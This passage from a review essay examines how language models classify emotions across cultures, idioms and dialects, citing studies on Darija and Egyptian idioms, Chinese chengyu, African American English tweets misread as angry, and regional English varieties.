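Giving the model the role of a reader from the writer's country did not raise its average score. The 15 matching pairs of role and writer averaged 74 per cent, the same as all pairs. Matching helped with Chinese events, on which GPT-4o scored 67 per cent in the role of a Chinese reader, 5 points above its average for those events. It made no difference for most other countries, and scores were slightly lower for Brazil and Finland.

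These results do not clearly show that models understand Western writers best. Turdubaeva and Lee stress the weak results for Chinese and Zambian events, on which all the models did poorly. But GPT-4o did better on events from India (78 per cent), Honduras (79) and Malawi (80) than on events from the United States (73) or Sweden (69). The dataset consists mostly of students' reports from decades ago, all in English translation. The differences may arise because students in some countries wrote fuller descriptions or had better translators.

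Telling a model to answer as a Zambian shows what the model associates with Zambia, so the study doesn't measure how Zambian readers would interpret Swedish events. It does show that the instruction has little effect, which is consistent with GPT-4's nearly uniform answers in CuLEmo.

The errors were similar across roles. Models most often confused guilt with shame and anger with disgust, and they labelled many unpleasant events as sadness. Mistral correctly labelled 95 per cent of the sad events, but it also labelled so many other events as sadness that its precision was very low. CuLEmo can't detect either of the two most common confusions because it counts shame as guilt and has no disgust label.

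### Friendliness, pride and the wrong America

Models may know a country's customs and still misjudge how freely its people express a feeling. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with an earlier survey by Cristina Salvador and her colleagues. In that survey, 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions in four everyday situations. "Engaging" emotions, such as friendly feelings and guilt, tie people together, while "disengaging" emotions, such as pride and anger, set a person apart. Latin Americans said they would express engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans said the opposite.

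All six models got the Latin American pattern right and the European American pattern wrong. When playing a European American, they rated engaging emotions higher, especially positive ones such as friendliness. This is surprising, because American text is plentiful in training data and models usually score best on American answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training for pleasant conversation, which rewards friendly replies. If so, the same training could make a classifier expect an American writer to be friendlier than Americans are.

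The mistake mostly persisted when the team made the models choose between two emotions instead of rating each one. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the human pattern. The choice format did fix another error in most of the models, that of rating European Americans as more expressive overall than Latin Americans.

The team gave the models the Mexican and Chilean roles in Spanish, as in the survey, and then in English. The English prompts brought all six models closer to the human results. This matches Gemma's results on the Japanese scenes, even though models handle Spanish well. In CuLEmo, however, GPT-4 scored about the same in both languages for Mexico.

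The models' answers also varied far less than people's. To measure this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated an effective number of ratings, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is the share of answers at each point of the scale. The value is 1 if all the answers are the same, 2 if they are split evenly between two points, and 6 if they are spread evenly over all six. For the United States, the average was 4.9 for people and 2.8 for the models, and for Mexico it was 5.3 for people and 3.3 for the models.

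The comparison isn't quite fair, since the human figure comes from several hundred people and the model's from repeating one prompt 190 times, and one person's answers would be expected to vary less than a group's. But users who ask a model how "Americans" would feel are in effect asking about a group, and they get something closer to one person's opinion. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, added variety for only two of the models and did not reliably bring any of them closer to the human results.

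### Results on newer models

CuLEmo tested models from 2024 or earlier, and CEDAR tested models from as late as 2025. The tests of 2026 models each differ from these two in some important way.

*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026) contains 1,000 sentences that imply an emotion without any of the usual cue words. It doesn't compare countries, but it helps to show how much of CEDAR's difficulty is unrelated to culture. The best of seven models, GPT-5.5, reached a macro F1 of 0.67, so even a strong model makes many mistakes on implied emotions when cultural differences aren't involved.

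GPT-5.5 also made different mistakes from the older models. It labelled only 20 per cent of the joyful sentences as joy, and most of the others as relief. It used "embarrassment" too often, while the models in CEDAR used it too rarely. Dai and colleagues class both relief and embarrassment as calm emotions, so newer models may no longer lean towards activated emotions, though the two tests define their labels differently.

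The newest evidence comparing cultures concerns pictures. In *ArtECulture*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) collected labels for 6,792 artworks from speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic, who lived mostly in Britain, China and Egypt. For a picture of a solitary person looking at the moon, Chinese speakers chose sadness, while English and Arabic speakers chose contentment. The researchers then had sixteen models predict each group's majority label from nine categories.

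| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Overall | Overall, with cultural notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 42% | 32% | 44.1% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 51% | 33% | 47.9% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59% | 51% | 40% | 49.9% | 56.6% |

All three prompts named the target culture, and the three models are newer than any in CEDAR, yet their overall scores are close to the 47 per cent of CEDAR's best model. The tests are too different to compare directly, and interpreting a painting may be harder than interpreting a story. But scores are still highest for English and lowest for Arabic, a pattern that held for nearly all of the 16 models.

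The last column shows the results of a method that helped more than naming the country. From the training pictures, the team counted how often each culture gave each emotion to pictures containing a particular thing, such as a full moon. A model wrote a short explanation for each association, and two other models and native speakers checked the explanations. The tested model received the explanations that matched the picture before answering. GPT-5.5's score for Chinese viewers rose from 42 to 61 per cent. Open models that the team trained directly on the pictures and labels scored higher still, at 66 to 69 per cent overall. This supports those who want local judges, but it took a lot of local data, with about 74,000 answers in the training set, roughly 25,000 for each language.

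### Disagreement inside a country

A test that gives each country one answer can hide disagreement within that country. In the older collection from which Chen and colleagues took most of their pictures, a majority of English speakers chose the same emotion for only 43 per cent of pictures, and a majority of Arabic speakers did so for 40 per cent. The team discarded the rest. Even for the pictures they kept, people in the same language group agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

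The groups still differed by more than individual taste can explain. A majority vote cancels out much of the variation between individuals, so if culture made no difference, the three groups' majority labels should agree better than single viewers do. They agreed much less, at 0.09 on a comparable scale. The three groups gave the same label to 14 per cent of the pictures and three different labels to 20 per cent.

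Dai and colleagues count 8,162 text items in CEDAR, treating each language version of a scene separately, and in 6,477 of them (79 per cent) at least one annotator disagreed with the majority. If each of five annotators independently had a 73 per cent chance of choosing the majority label, all five would agree on about 21 per cent of items, which is close to the share observed. So roughly a quarter of native speakers' answers may differ from their own group's majority label. Two additional annotators per language checked a sample of the labels, and their agreement, measured as an F1 score, ranged from 0.65 in Hindi to 0.81 in English, so people cannot be expected to get a perfect score on CEDAR either.

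Some of the models' wrong answers matched the second most common human answer. The team rescored four models, counting either of the two most common human labels for each scene as correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had a macro F1 of 0.63 in English and 0.58 in Japanese, a much smaller gap than in its accuracy, which was 62 per cent in English and 30 per cent in Japanese. The change of measure may partly explain why the gap shrank, but it seems likely that Claude often chose an emotion that many Japanese speakers also chose, while the majority chose embarrassment. In Swahili it scored only 0.36, so its answers there were further from what people said.

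CuLEmo's figures are harder to interpret because its panels were small and Belay and colleagues did not ask a second panel in any country. Suppose that 60 per cent of people in every country would be angry about some event and 40 per cent neutral, so there is no cultural difference. A panel of five will have an angry majority about 68 per cent of the time. Two such panels will agree on 57 per cent of events like this (0.68² + 0.32²), which is slightly more than the best-matched countries in CuLEmo. If 80 per cent of people would be angry, two panels will agree 89 per cent of the time. To tell how much of the disagreement between countries is cultural, we therefore need to know how divided people are within each one. Belay and colleagues could find out by recruiting a second panel in each country and counting how often its majority label matches the first panel's.

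## Idioms, metaphors and bodily expressions

A reader can understand every word of a sentence and still miss the emotion it expresses. In Darija, the everyday Arabic of Morocco, "the heart cooled" can mean that something has satisfied the speaker, while in English a cooling heart suggests lost affection. Researchers who are optimistic about transfer across cultures see such phrases as vocabulary that larger models will eventually learn. Others see a lasting barrier, because an idiom also conveys attitudes that people pick up by living in a community.

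Most tests of idioms check only whether a model knows what they mean, not whether it recognizes the emotion they convey. *Chengyu-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese idiom that literally describes people brushing off their hats and celebrating together. It refers to people who celebrate early because they expect to profit from cronyism or corruption. The people in the idiom are happy, but the writer who uses it disapproves of them. A model could explain the idiom correctly and still label the sentence as joy.

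### One idiom, four classifiers

*Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026) includes a test sentence in which the speaker uses the image of a cooling heart to express satisfaction at seeing a man get what he deserved. The four usual ways of classifying text could misclassify it for different reasons.

In Darija, "heart" and "cooled" together can express satisfaction, but neither word does so alone. A word list scores them separately and averages the results, so it misses this meaning. A list translated from English also gives "cooled" its English associations. Darija has no standard spelling, so the program may not find the words at all.

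A fine-tuned classifier could learn the idiom from posts that Moroccans have labelled, but a training set of a few thousand posts may contain any particular idiom only once or not at all. The classifier then has to rely on the surrounding words, which can be ambiguous, since a person who writes that somebody got what he deserved may be pleased or bitter.

Another common method is to translate the sentence into English and classify the translation, so the result depends on the translator. The table shows a word-for-word version and translations from three models, with our guess at the label an English classifier would assign to each.

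| Translator | Translation of the idiom | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Word for word | my heart cooled | sadness |
| GPT-4.1 | it eased my heart | relief |
| Atlas-Chat 27B | it warmed my heart | joy |
| Jais 590M | I felt like he had taken my heart | love |

All three models' translations express a pleasant feeling, so a polarity classifier would probably label each one correctly, but a classifier with finer labels would give three different answers. "It warmed my heart" also suggests tenderness, which is the wrong feeling if the man received a punishment he deserved.

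A large language model can process the Darija directly, and it doesn't need an English version if the idiom appeared often enough in its training data. GPT-4.1's translation suggests that it interpreted the idiom roughly correctly. It was less successful with a phrase about a man who buys fish while they are still in the sea. The phrase means that he pays for something that doesn't exist yet, but GPT-4.1's translation still referred to fish.

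### Which metaphors recur

Many emotional expressions follow patterns that appear in unrelated languages. The linguist Zoltán Kövecses studies these patterns as conceptual metaphors, in which people systematically describe one thing in terms of another. For example, "boiling with rage" and "letting off steam" both describe an angry person as a container under pressure.

Kövecses (2010), in *Metaphor and Culture*, reports the metaphor of an angry person as a pressurized container in languages including English, Japanese, Chinese, Hungarian, Wolof, Zulu and Polish. He thinks it recurs because anger raises skin temperature, blood pressure and heart rate in people everywhere. Happiness is "up" in English, Chinese and Hungarian, perhaps because happy people jump about and the corners of their mouths rise.

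Languages differ in which bodily signs of anger they emphasise. According to Kövecses, English and Hungarian give equal weight to heat and pressure, Chinese emphasises pressure, and the Ilongot of the Philippines describe a general state of arousal. The emphasis can also change over time. He cites research that found heat prominent in English texts between 850 and 950, pressure dominant later, and both together from the fourteenth century. English speakers' bodies presumably reacted to anger the same way throughout, so something in the culture must have changed the emphasis.

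Even a shared metaphor can take different forms. Yu (2009), in *Metaphorical expressions of anger and happiness in English and Chinese*, finds that both languages treat anger as heat, but English uses fire and fluid while Chinese uses fire and gas. A classifier that associates boiling with anger may therefore miss a Chinese expression that describes anger as gas. *ANGER metaphors in American English and Kabyle* compares English with a Berber language of Algeria. The container metaphor is common in both languages and ranks first in English, but fire ranks first in Kabyle.

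Speakers of different languages also place feelings in different organs. English, Russian and Spanish speakers all describe the body as a container for anger, but differ in which body part they mention most. Indonesian speakers place many feelings in the *hati*, literally the liver, where English speakers would say the heart. A literal translation can therefore make hurt feelings look like a physical illness, which can mislead a program that screens for depression.

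Some reported differences between languages may come from how linguists collect metaphors. *Universality versus variation in the conceptualization of ANGER* (Kövecses, Benczes and colleagues, 2024) compared dictionaries with large collections of real texts in English, Hungarian and Russian. For American English, it found 20 metaphors for anger in the dictionaries and 53 in 2,000 examples of the word "anger" from the texts. The most prominent metaphor was anger as a dangerous animal in the dictionaries and anger as an object in the texts. If one researcher uses a dictionary for English and another uses newspapers for Russian, the two languages may look more different than they are.

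Kövecses's "body-based social constructionism" lies between Ekman's view and Barrett's, because the body supplies the material and each culture chooses what to use. On this account, a reader could work out some foreign idioms without having met them. The cooling heart makes sense if anger is heat and justice ends the anger. But English speakers also describe affection as warmth, and on that metaphor a cooling heart means a loss of affection, so a reader still has to learn which metaphor Darija speakers have in mind.

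### Emotions expressed through the body

Some bodily expressions are literal. Someone who scuffs their feet along the floor is really moving their feet, and the reader has to infer the sadness. For *CHEER-Ekman* (Duong, Luong and colleagues, 2025), two annotators labelled 1,350 English sentences in which a body part expresses a feeling, giving each sentence one of Ekman's six emotions. They could also see up to three preceding sentences. The literal meaning is usually clear, so the test measures how well a model recognises the feeling.

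| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, asked for the emotion | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked for the emotion | 0.32 |
| BERT, trained on labelled sentences | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing sentences in sets of four | 0.51 |

The last method uses Llama as the rater in best-worst scaling, which Mohammad used to collect word scores from people. The researchers labeled each sentence with the emotion on which it scored highest. The same model did much better this way than when asked for the emotion directly, so its low score in the direct test is partly due to how the researchers asked.

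These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and a current one would probably do better. The sentences and labels are all in English, so a score near 0.5 in Hausa would not by itself show that Hausa speakers express emotion through the body in an unfamiliar way.

Some of the errors are also debatable. One sentence describes 28,000 people holding up lighters at a concert while the hair on the writer's arms begins to rise. The annotators labeled it surprise, and the model predicted joy. Many readers would call the feeling awe, which is not one of the six options.

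### Do larger models know what idioms mean?

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest support for the optimists. Native speakers collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages, and models chose each idiom's figurative meaning from four options without seeing it in a sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 95 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 89 per cent. Qwen 3 4B, a small model, scored 33 per cent, slightly better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In the twelve languages and dialects with the least data, including Yoruba, Javanese and Kazakh, Gemini still scored 92.5 per cent.

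Model size isn't the only factor in performance. A DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters scored 38 per cent, while Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion, scored 79 per cent. The best model almost overcomes the barrier in Yoruba and Kazakh, so the barrier doesn't look permanent, at least for meaning.

The same models did badly when the words were meant literally. In the languages with the least data, Gemini chose the right meaning for 95 per cent of figurative uses in sentences and conversations but only 53 per cent of literal ones. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, the figures were 99 and 40 per cent. This could cause the opposite error in emotion classification. R'baiti and colleagues mention a Darija idiom, "the bird flew away from him", for someone who has lost his mind. A classifier that favours the idiomatic meaning might misread a message about a real bird that flew away.

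The literal scores may exaggerate the problem. The question in both cases was what the phrase means, and a model could reasonably take that as a request for the idiom's usual definition. The model might do better if asked how the writer feels.

*Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on English and Arabic proverbs and on Kinayat, a new set of 325 Egyptian Arabic idioms taken from a book published in 1949. For each proverb or idiom, the models chose between a correct explanation and a false one. Average accuracy was 91 per cent for English proverbs, 87 per cent for Arabic proverbs and 76 per cent for Egyptian idioms.

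Random guessing between two options would be right half the time. If the models guessed whenever they couldn't identify the answer, these scores imply that they identified about 82 per cent of the English proverbs, 73 per cent of the Arabic ones and 53 per cent of the Egyptian idioms without guessing. That gap is wider than the one between the raw scores. But the three sets differ in form as well as culture. A proverb is usually a whole sentence whose message a reader can work out, while an idiom may be a short phrase with few clues.

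Models seem to work out what some proverbs mean. When researchers removed the last word of each proverb, the models supplied it for 75 per cent of the English proverbs on average but only 11 per cent of the Arabic ones. They can't have memorised many of the Arabic proverbs word for word, yet they usually chose the right explanation for them.

Attia and colleagues also tested whether models could use a subset of 150 familiar idioms. The table gives the best score on each task, and its last two rows cover only the 104 idioms whose connotation three native speakers agreed on.

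| Task | What it measures | Guessing | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right explanation | meaning | 50% | 95% |
| The same, with the idiom in a sentence | meaning | 50% | 99% |
| Choose the idiom that fits a sentence | use | 50% | 85% |
| Label the idiom positive, negative or neutral | feeling | 33% | 86% |
| Label its explanation in the same way | feeling | 33% | 89% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o each scored 95 per cent on the first task. The average was 79 per cent in this part of the study, which used more subtly wrong explanations. Adding a sentence that used the idiom raised the average to 89 per cent. This is encouraging for emotion classification, because the text given to a classifier usually shows the idiom in use.

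### The Darija test

R'baiti and colleagues tested 19 systems on 423 Darija expressions and 1,801 sentences. They also tested meaning by having the systems translate each expression into English and, in a separate task, choose between a literal translation and one that conveyed the intended meaning.

GPT-4.1 did best at translating without examples. On a 1-to-5 scale for preserving meaning, it averaged 3.1 for expressions alone and 3.8 for sentences. Of 100 of its translations checked by hand, 57 were correct and 43 were too literal. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to GPT-4.1, while the smaller open models did much worse.

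The choice between two translations produced stranger results. The table shows accuracy on expressions alone, before and after the researchers added six worked examples to the prompt.

| Model | No examples | Six examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 50% |
| Jais 6.7B | 4% | 50% |

Six examples can't teach a model hundreds of other idioms, so the large gains for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet suggest that the question alone had not made clear which kind of translation was correct. The examples may also have taught the models to choose whichever option sounds more like normal English. A model can then pick "He is an evasive person" over "There is dough in his belly" without understanding the Darija. This helps less when a model has to write the translation itself, and GPT-4.1's average score for expressions rose only from 3.1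 to 3.8 with examples.

The scores of 50 per cent are probably weak evidence of how well the models handle idioms. Eight of the 16 models in this part of the test scored either 50.1 or 50.4 per cent when given examples, most likely because they answered nearly every question with the same letter.

The test may also overstate how well the models do, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash proposed some of the expressions and Gemini wrote many of the sentences. Native speakers checked everything, but idioms that no model could have suggested are less likely to be included.

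### Do they know how idioms feel?

Kinayat's connotation task tests the recognition of feeling more directly. Three native Egyptian speakers labelled each idiom and proverb as positive, negative or neutral, and Attia and colleagues scored the models only on items where all three agreed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, matching the speakers on 86 per cent of idioms and 74 per cent of proverbs.

The researchers then replaced each idiom or proverb with an explanation of its meaning. Average accuracy rose by 22 points for idioms and 18 for proverbs. Much of the models' apparent difficulty with emotion therefore came from misinterpreting the expressions. But the best score on idioms rose only from 86 to 89 per cent, so even with the explanations the best model disagreed with a unanimous panel on about one idiom in ten.

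Models do better on well-known Chinese idioms. Fu and colleagues asked eight models whether each of 540 idioms was positive or negative, and all eight were right at least 95 per cent of the time, even though several idioms contain misleading words, like the one about celebrating with hats. Chinese idioms appear in dictionaries and many other texts, so models have many chances to learn their connotations. The test was also easier than the Egyptian one because the team removed neutral idioms and those with disputed connotations.

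The same eight models were less reliable at judging whether a writer had used an idiom correctly, scoring from 55 to 83 per cent. In one example of misuse, someone wishes "smooth sailing" to a man who has just lost his family. A model can correctly classify this idiom as positive and still fail to detect that it is cruel here. A classifier needs more than an idiom's usual label to identify the writer's emotion, since the writer may be sincere, tactless or sarcastic.

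Models may also recognise whether a feeling is positive or negative but misjudge its strength. *Limitations in cultural context* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared native Chinese speakers with Chinese and international language models on 200 words and 225 sentences. The models closely matched people on polarity and did better than a traditional word list. But they generally exaggerated intensity, valence and arousal, especially for words about sensory experience and for ironic sentences. The study measured feeling, but mostly in words and sentences that aren't idioms.

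Geng and colleagues attribute the models' ratings partly to their lack of bodies. They also suggest that exaggerated writing in the training data contributes, and since this could produce the same ratings, their experiment can't establish that lacking a body is a cause. The study covers only Chinese, so it also can't show whether models misjudge irony more in Chinese than in English.

*Cultural Bias Matters* (2025) covers metaphors in English and Chinese material that combines text and images. The multilingual model LaBSE classified sentiment almost equally well in both languages, with an F1 of 0.70 on the English text and 0.69 on the Chinese, so a classifier can evidently learn the Chinese metaphors too. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Llama models did worse, particularly in Chinese.

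### Supplying what is missing

If the problem is missing knowledge, developers should be able to supply it. The simplest way is to put the idiom's meaning in the prompt, as the Kinayat researchers in effect did with their explanations. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) reports a similar benefit. When GPT-4o scored how well sentences conveyed an idiom's meaning, its scores were closer to people's if the prompt included that meaning.

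Teaching a model about a culture in general seems to help less. In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) fine-tuned four models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions about Arab customs and everyday life. The models did not reliably improve on Egyptian idioms or Arabic proverbs. Training on Arabic poems with explanations raised accuracy on the idioms by 2.3 points, or three or four idioms out of 150. That was the only clear gain among 15 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

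This weakens the idea that understanding an idiom follows naturally from knowing the culture, but not the optimists' view as a whole. The team used about 1,000 training examples per subject, and probably few of them explained the idioms in the test. A person could also know a lot about Egyptian weddings and food without knowing a particular phrase.

Idiom lists are a more direct fix. AIPSeLEX, one of the Arabic resources that R'baiti and colleagues review, gives a polarity for each of 3,632 idioms and proverbs in Modern Standard and Egyptian Arabic. A program searches a text for whole phrases from the list, allowing for small differences in wording and spelling, and uses their polarity. A similar list for Darija could mark the cooling heart as positive before a word list scored "cooled". The reported accuracy of 98.6 per cent is for finding the phrases, not for how often their polarity fits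 the sentence.

Fu and colleagues describe IdiomKB, which gives the meanings of 8,643 idioms in Chinese, English and Japanese. A developer would still need a model or a native speaker to judge the feeling each idiom expresses.

Native speakers often disagree about the feeling an idiom or proverb conveys. The three Egyptians in the Kinayat study gave the same label to 69 per cent of the idioms and only 53 per cent of the proverbs. Some of the idioms may be unfamiliar to younger speakers, since the book they come from is more than 75 years old. A list with one polarity per phrase would hide these disagreements unless it also recorded how many speakers chose each label, as KOTE does for Korean comments.

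## Dialect within one language: anger read into African American English

African American English offers a way to test whether translation and scarce data caused all the errors. If they did, classifiers should work about equally well for everyone who writes in English. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), over 30 million people speak this variety, which has its own consistent grammar. For example, it has "he woke" where Standard American English has "he is woke" (Blodgett and O'Connor, *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, 2017).

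In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) collected 830,000 tweets aligned with African American demographics and found that tools for identifying languages and parsing grammar did poorly on them. They warned that sentiment analysis might misread dialect speakers' opinions or omit them, as could happen if a filter for English discarded their posts. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) compares tools such as VADER and TextBlob on sentences that should score alike, and warns that harmless sentences in African American English can get high toxicity scores. The most detailed evidence on emotions comes from Los Angeles.

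### Measuring dialect in a tweet

Dorn and colleagues started with 5.8 million tweets posted from Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014. They removed very short tweets and those with links, which left 2.7 million. The tweets had no dialect labels, so the team estimated dialect from the text.

A program checked each tweet for about 15 features of the dialect, including "ain't", "be" for habits ("I be out every Friday"), "done" for completed actions ("she done left already"), a missing "is" or "are" ("she a nurse") and slang such as "finna". Each feature got a score from 0 to 1, and the average of these scores was the tweet's dialect density. The team called a tweet dialect-heavy if its density was at least 0.07.

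That threshold is low. If each feature is simply present or absent, one feature gives a density of 1/15, or about 0.067, and two give 0.13, so two are enough to reach it. The measure does seem to pick up the dialect, since density correlated at 0.68 with the African American share of the writer's neighbourhood. But it can't identify a writer's race, because many African Americans don't write this way and some other people do.

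### False anger and missed joy

Twelve people labelled a sample of 875 tweets, about half of them dialect-heavy. They marked each of seven emotions as absent, slightly present or strongly present. Three of the twelve were African Americans fluent in the dialect. The team used only their answers to set the correct labels for dialect-heavy tweets, and everyone's answers for the rest.

SpanEmo wrongly marked anger in 25 per cent of the non-angry tweets in General American English and 60 per cent of those in African American English. The table shows the four classifiers that did best overall. Latimer is a version of GPT-4o-mini that its developers trained further on oral histories, folk tales and grassroots publications.

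| Classifier | False positive rate for anger, average | Rate on dialect-heavy tweets, compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 2.8 times as high |
| Latimer | 11% | 2.6 times as high |
| RoBERTa trained on GoEmotions | 15% | 2.3 times as high |
| SpanEmo | 37% | 2.3 times as high |

GPT-4o-mini has the largest ratio, but SpanEmo makes many more mistakes, partly because the team counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo gave it a score of at least 0.05. A higher cutoff would produce fewer false alarms for both groups of tweets, and might widen or narrow the gap between them.

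The classifiers also overlooked joy. GPT-4o-mini missed it four times as often in dialect-heavy tweets, and SpanEmo 1.8 times as often.

None of this shows up in average scores. Averaged across the seven emotions, GPT-4o-mini's precision was 0.55 on the whole sample and 0.57 on the dialect-heavy tweets, and its recall was 0.70 and 0.69. Opposite errors on different emotions can cancel out in an average, and precision also depends on how common an emotion is. Suppose a classifier finds 80 per cent of the angry tweets in each of two groups of 100. In the first group, 20 tweets are angry and the false positive rate is 10 per cent, so it correctly labels 16 tweets angry and wrongly labels 8. In the second, 40 are angry and the false positive rate is 25 per cent, so it correctly labels 32 and wrongly labels 15. Precision is almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.68, but a tweet that is not angry is 2.5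 times as likely to be labelled angry in the second group.

### Is swearing the cause?

Dorn and colleagues attribute much of the false anger to profanity, which two of their dialect features involve. One is the n-word, which African Americans may use neutrally or warmly. The other is "ass" as an intensifier, as in "some random-ass bar", or as a stand-in for a person. The team used linear regressions to estimate how strongly each feature affected the labels each person and classifier gave. The table shows the average size of the effect.

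| Feature | Ingroup annotators | Outside annotators | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| "ass" | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The team suggests that outsiders mistake a style of speaking for hostility. The linguist Arthur Spears describes African American speakers adding words to make a phrase more entertaining, so that "Get out of bed" becomes "Get your lazy behind out of bed". A reader who doesn't know the style may take this as contempt. On anger, disgust and joy, the classifiers' labels generally matched the outsiders' labels more closely than those of the ingroup annotators.

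The ingroup annotators also agreed well with one another about anger, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.50 among the outsiders. The ingroup labels are therefore unlikely to be just noise.

Other results fit the explanation less well. The ingroup annotators marked more of every emotion than the outsiders, apart from disgust in dialect-heavy tweets, so the outsiders weren't simply more likely to see anger. In tweets with profanity, the two groups differed significantly on sadness, disgust and love, but not on anger. The dialect features together explained only about a fifth of the variation in the ingroup annotators' anger labels and about a quarter of the variation in SpanEmo's.

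The definition of dialect density also includes profanity, so dialect-heavy tweets tend to contain more of it. Swearing may therefore explain some of the gap, and white writers who swear might get false anger labels too. Comparing equally profane tweets in both dialects would show how much of the gap remains.

### Anger on a map

The team then ran the cheaper classifiers on all 2.7 million tweets and matched the tweets to neighbourhoods and census data. Predicted anger rose with a neighbourhood's African American share (r = 0.27) and fell with its White share (r = −0.51). Predicted joy fell with the African American share (r = −0.10) and rose with the White share (r = 0.27).

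A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation between neighbourhoods. The correlation with the share of White residents is much stronger, which suggests that the classifiers also predicted more anger in some neighbourhoods where other groups live. No one labelled the 2.7 million tweets by hand, so the map alone can't rule out that the residents were angrier than people elsewhere.

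However, the classification errors in the labelled sample are large enough to produce such a pattern alone. Suppose 20 per cent of tweets are angry in each of two neighbourhoods, but 10 per cent are dialect-heavy in the first and 50 per cent in the second. SpanEmo detects 91 per cent of angry tweets, but it also marks as angry 60 per cent of dialect-heavy tweets that are not angry and 25 per cent of other tweets that are not angry. It would therefore mark about 41 per cent of all tweets as angry in the first neighbourhood and 52 per cent in the second. A city official who saw these results on a map would wrongly think the second neighbourhood was angrier.

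### Different judges for different tweets

Different people labeled the two kinds of tweet, so some of the difference in error rates may come from the annotators. The ingroup annotators marked more anger than the outsiders, which leaves fewer tweets on which a prediction of anger counts as wrong. This should make the classifiers look better on dialect-heavy tweets, so the true gap could be larger, though we can't be sure of the direction.

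The number of judges may have the opposite effect, making dialect-heavy tweets less likely to count as angry. One or two people labelled each dialect-heavy tweet, while an average of 3.4 labelled each of the others. Dorn and colleagues describe their rule for combining the judges' answers in two ways. In one description, a single "strong" answer is enough for an emotion to count. If each judge independently had a 10 per cent chance of giving that answer for anger, a tweet would count as angry 10 per cent of the time with one judge and 27 per cent with three. In the other description, the most common answer decides, so the number of judges matters less.

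The study also used only three ingroup annotators, and slang has changed since 2014. Having those three label every tweet would be an easy way to remove the difference in judges.

### The same message in two dialects

Another way to avoid the problem is to give a model the same message in both dialects and compare its answers. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, did this with 20 short messages and 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models labeled the African American English version angry 15 percentage points more often. The difference was in this direction for all 19 models and was statistically significant for nine.

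This is strong evidence that wording alone can change the label, but all the messages expressed confrontation or frustration, so the test can't show how often models mislabel cheerful messages as angry. Törnberg created the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features to standard sentences, and real speakers might write them differently. Törnberg tested every model on the same 20 pairs, so an oddity in the pairs could affect all the results.

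A separate test changed only the name in a short biography. The models rated people with Black-associated names as more aggressive by about one percentage point on average. The two tests used different texts and traits, but their results suggest that testing a classifier only by changing names would miss most of the problem.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used real tweets instead. Crowd workers had rewritten 2,019 tweets in Standard American English, and three models rated both versions from 1 to 5 on traits such as aggression and calmness. The models gave the dialect versions higher scores for negative traits and lower scores for positive ones. The gaps were mostly small to moderate when a model rated one tweet at a time, but generally larger when it rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average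 gap grew by about 52 per cent. A company may therefore get more biased results if it asks a model to rank complaints by hostility than if it asks the model to rate each complaint separately.

### Australian, British and Indian English

Other varieties of English have received less attention. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected Google reviews and Reddit comments in Australian, British and Indian English. Native speakers labelled each text as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not. The team trained nine models on each variety. The table gives the models' average macro F1 on the variety they were trained on.

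| Task | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Polarity, Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The models had 1,648 Indian reviews to learn from and only 946 Australian ones, so scarce labelled data doesn't explain the low scores for Indian reviews. Unclear labels don't seem to explain them either. When a second person relabelled 50 texts from each variety, agreement on polarity was slightly higher for Indian English (kappa 0.65) than for Australian English (0.61).

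The choice of model matters. In an early trial, DistilBERT, a small model, scored 0.76 on the Indian reviews and 0.79 on the Australian ones. The much larger gap in the table may come partly from a few models that scored very low. Qwen, for example, averaged 0.45 on Google reviews across the three varieties.

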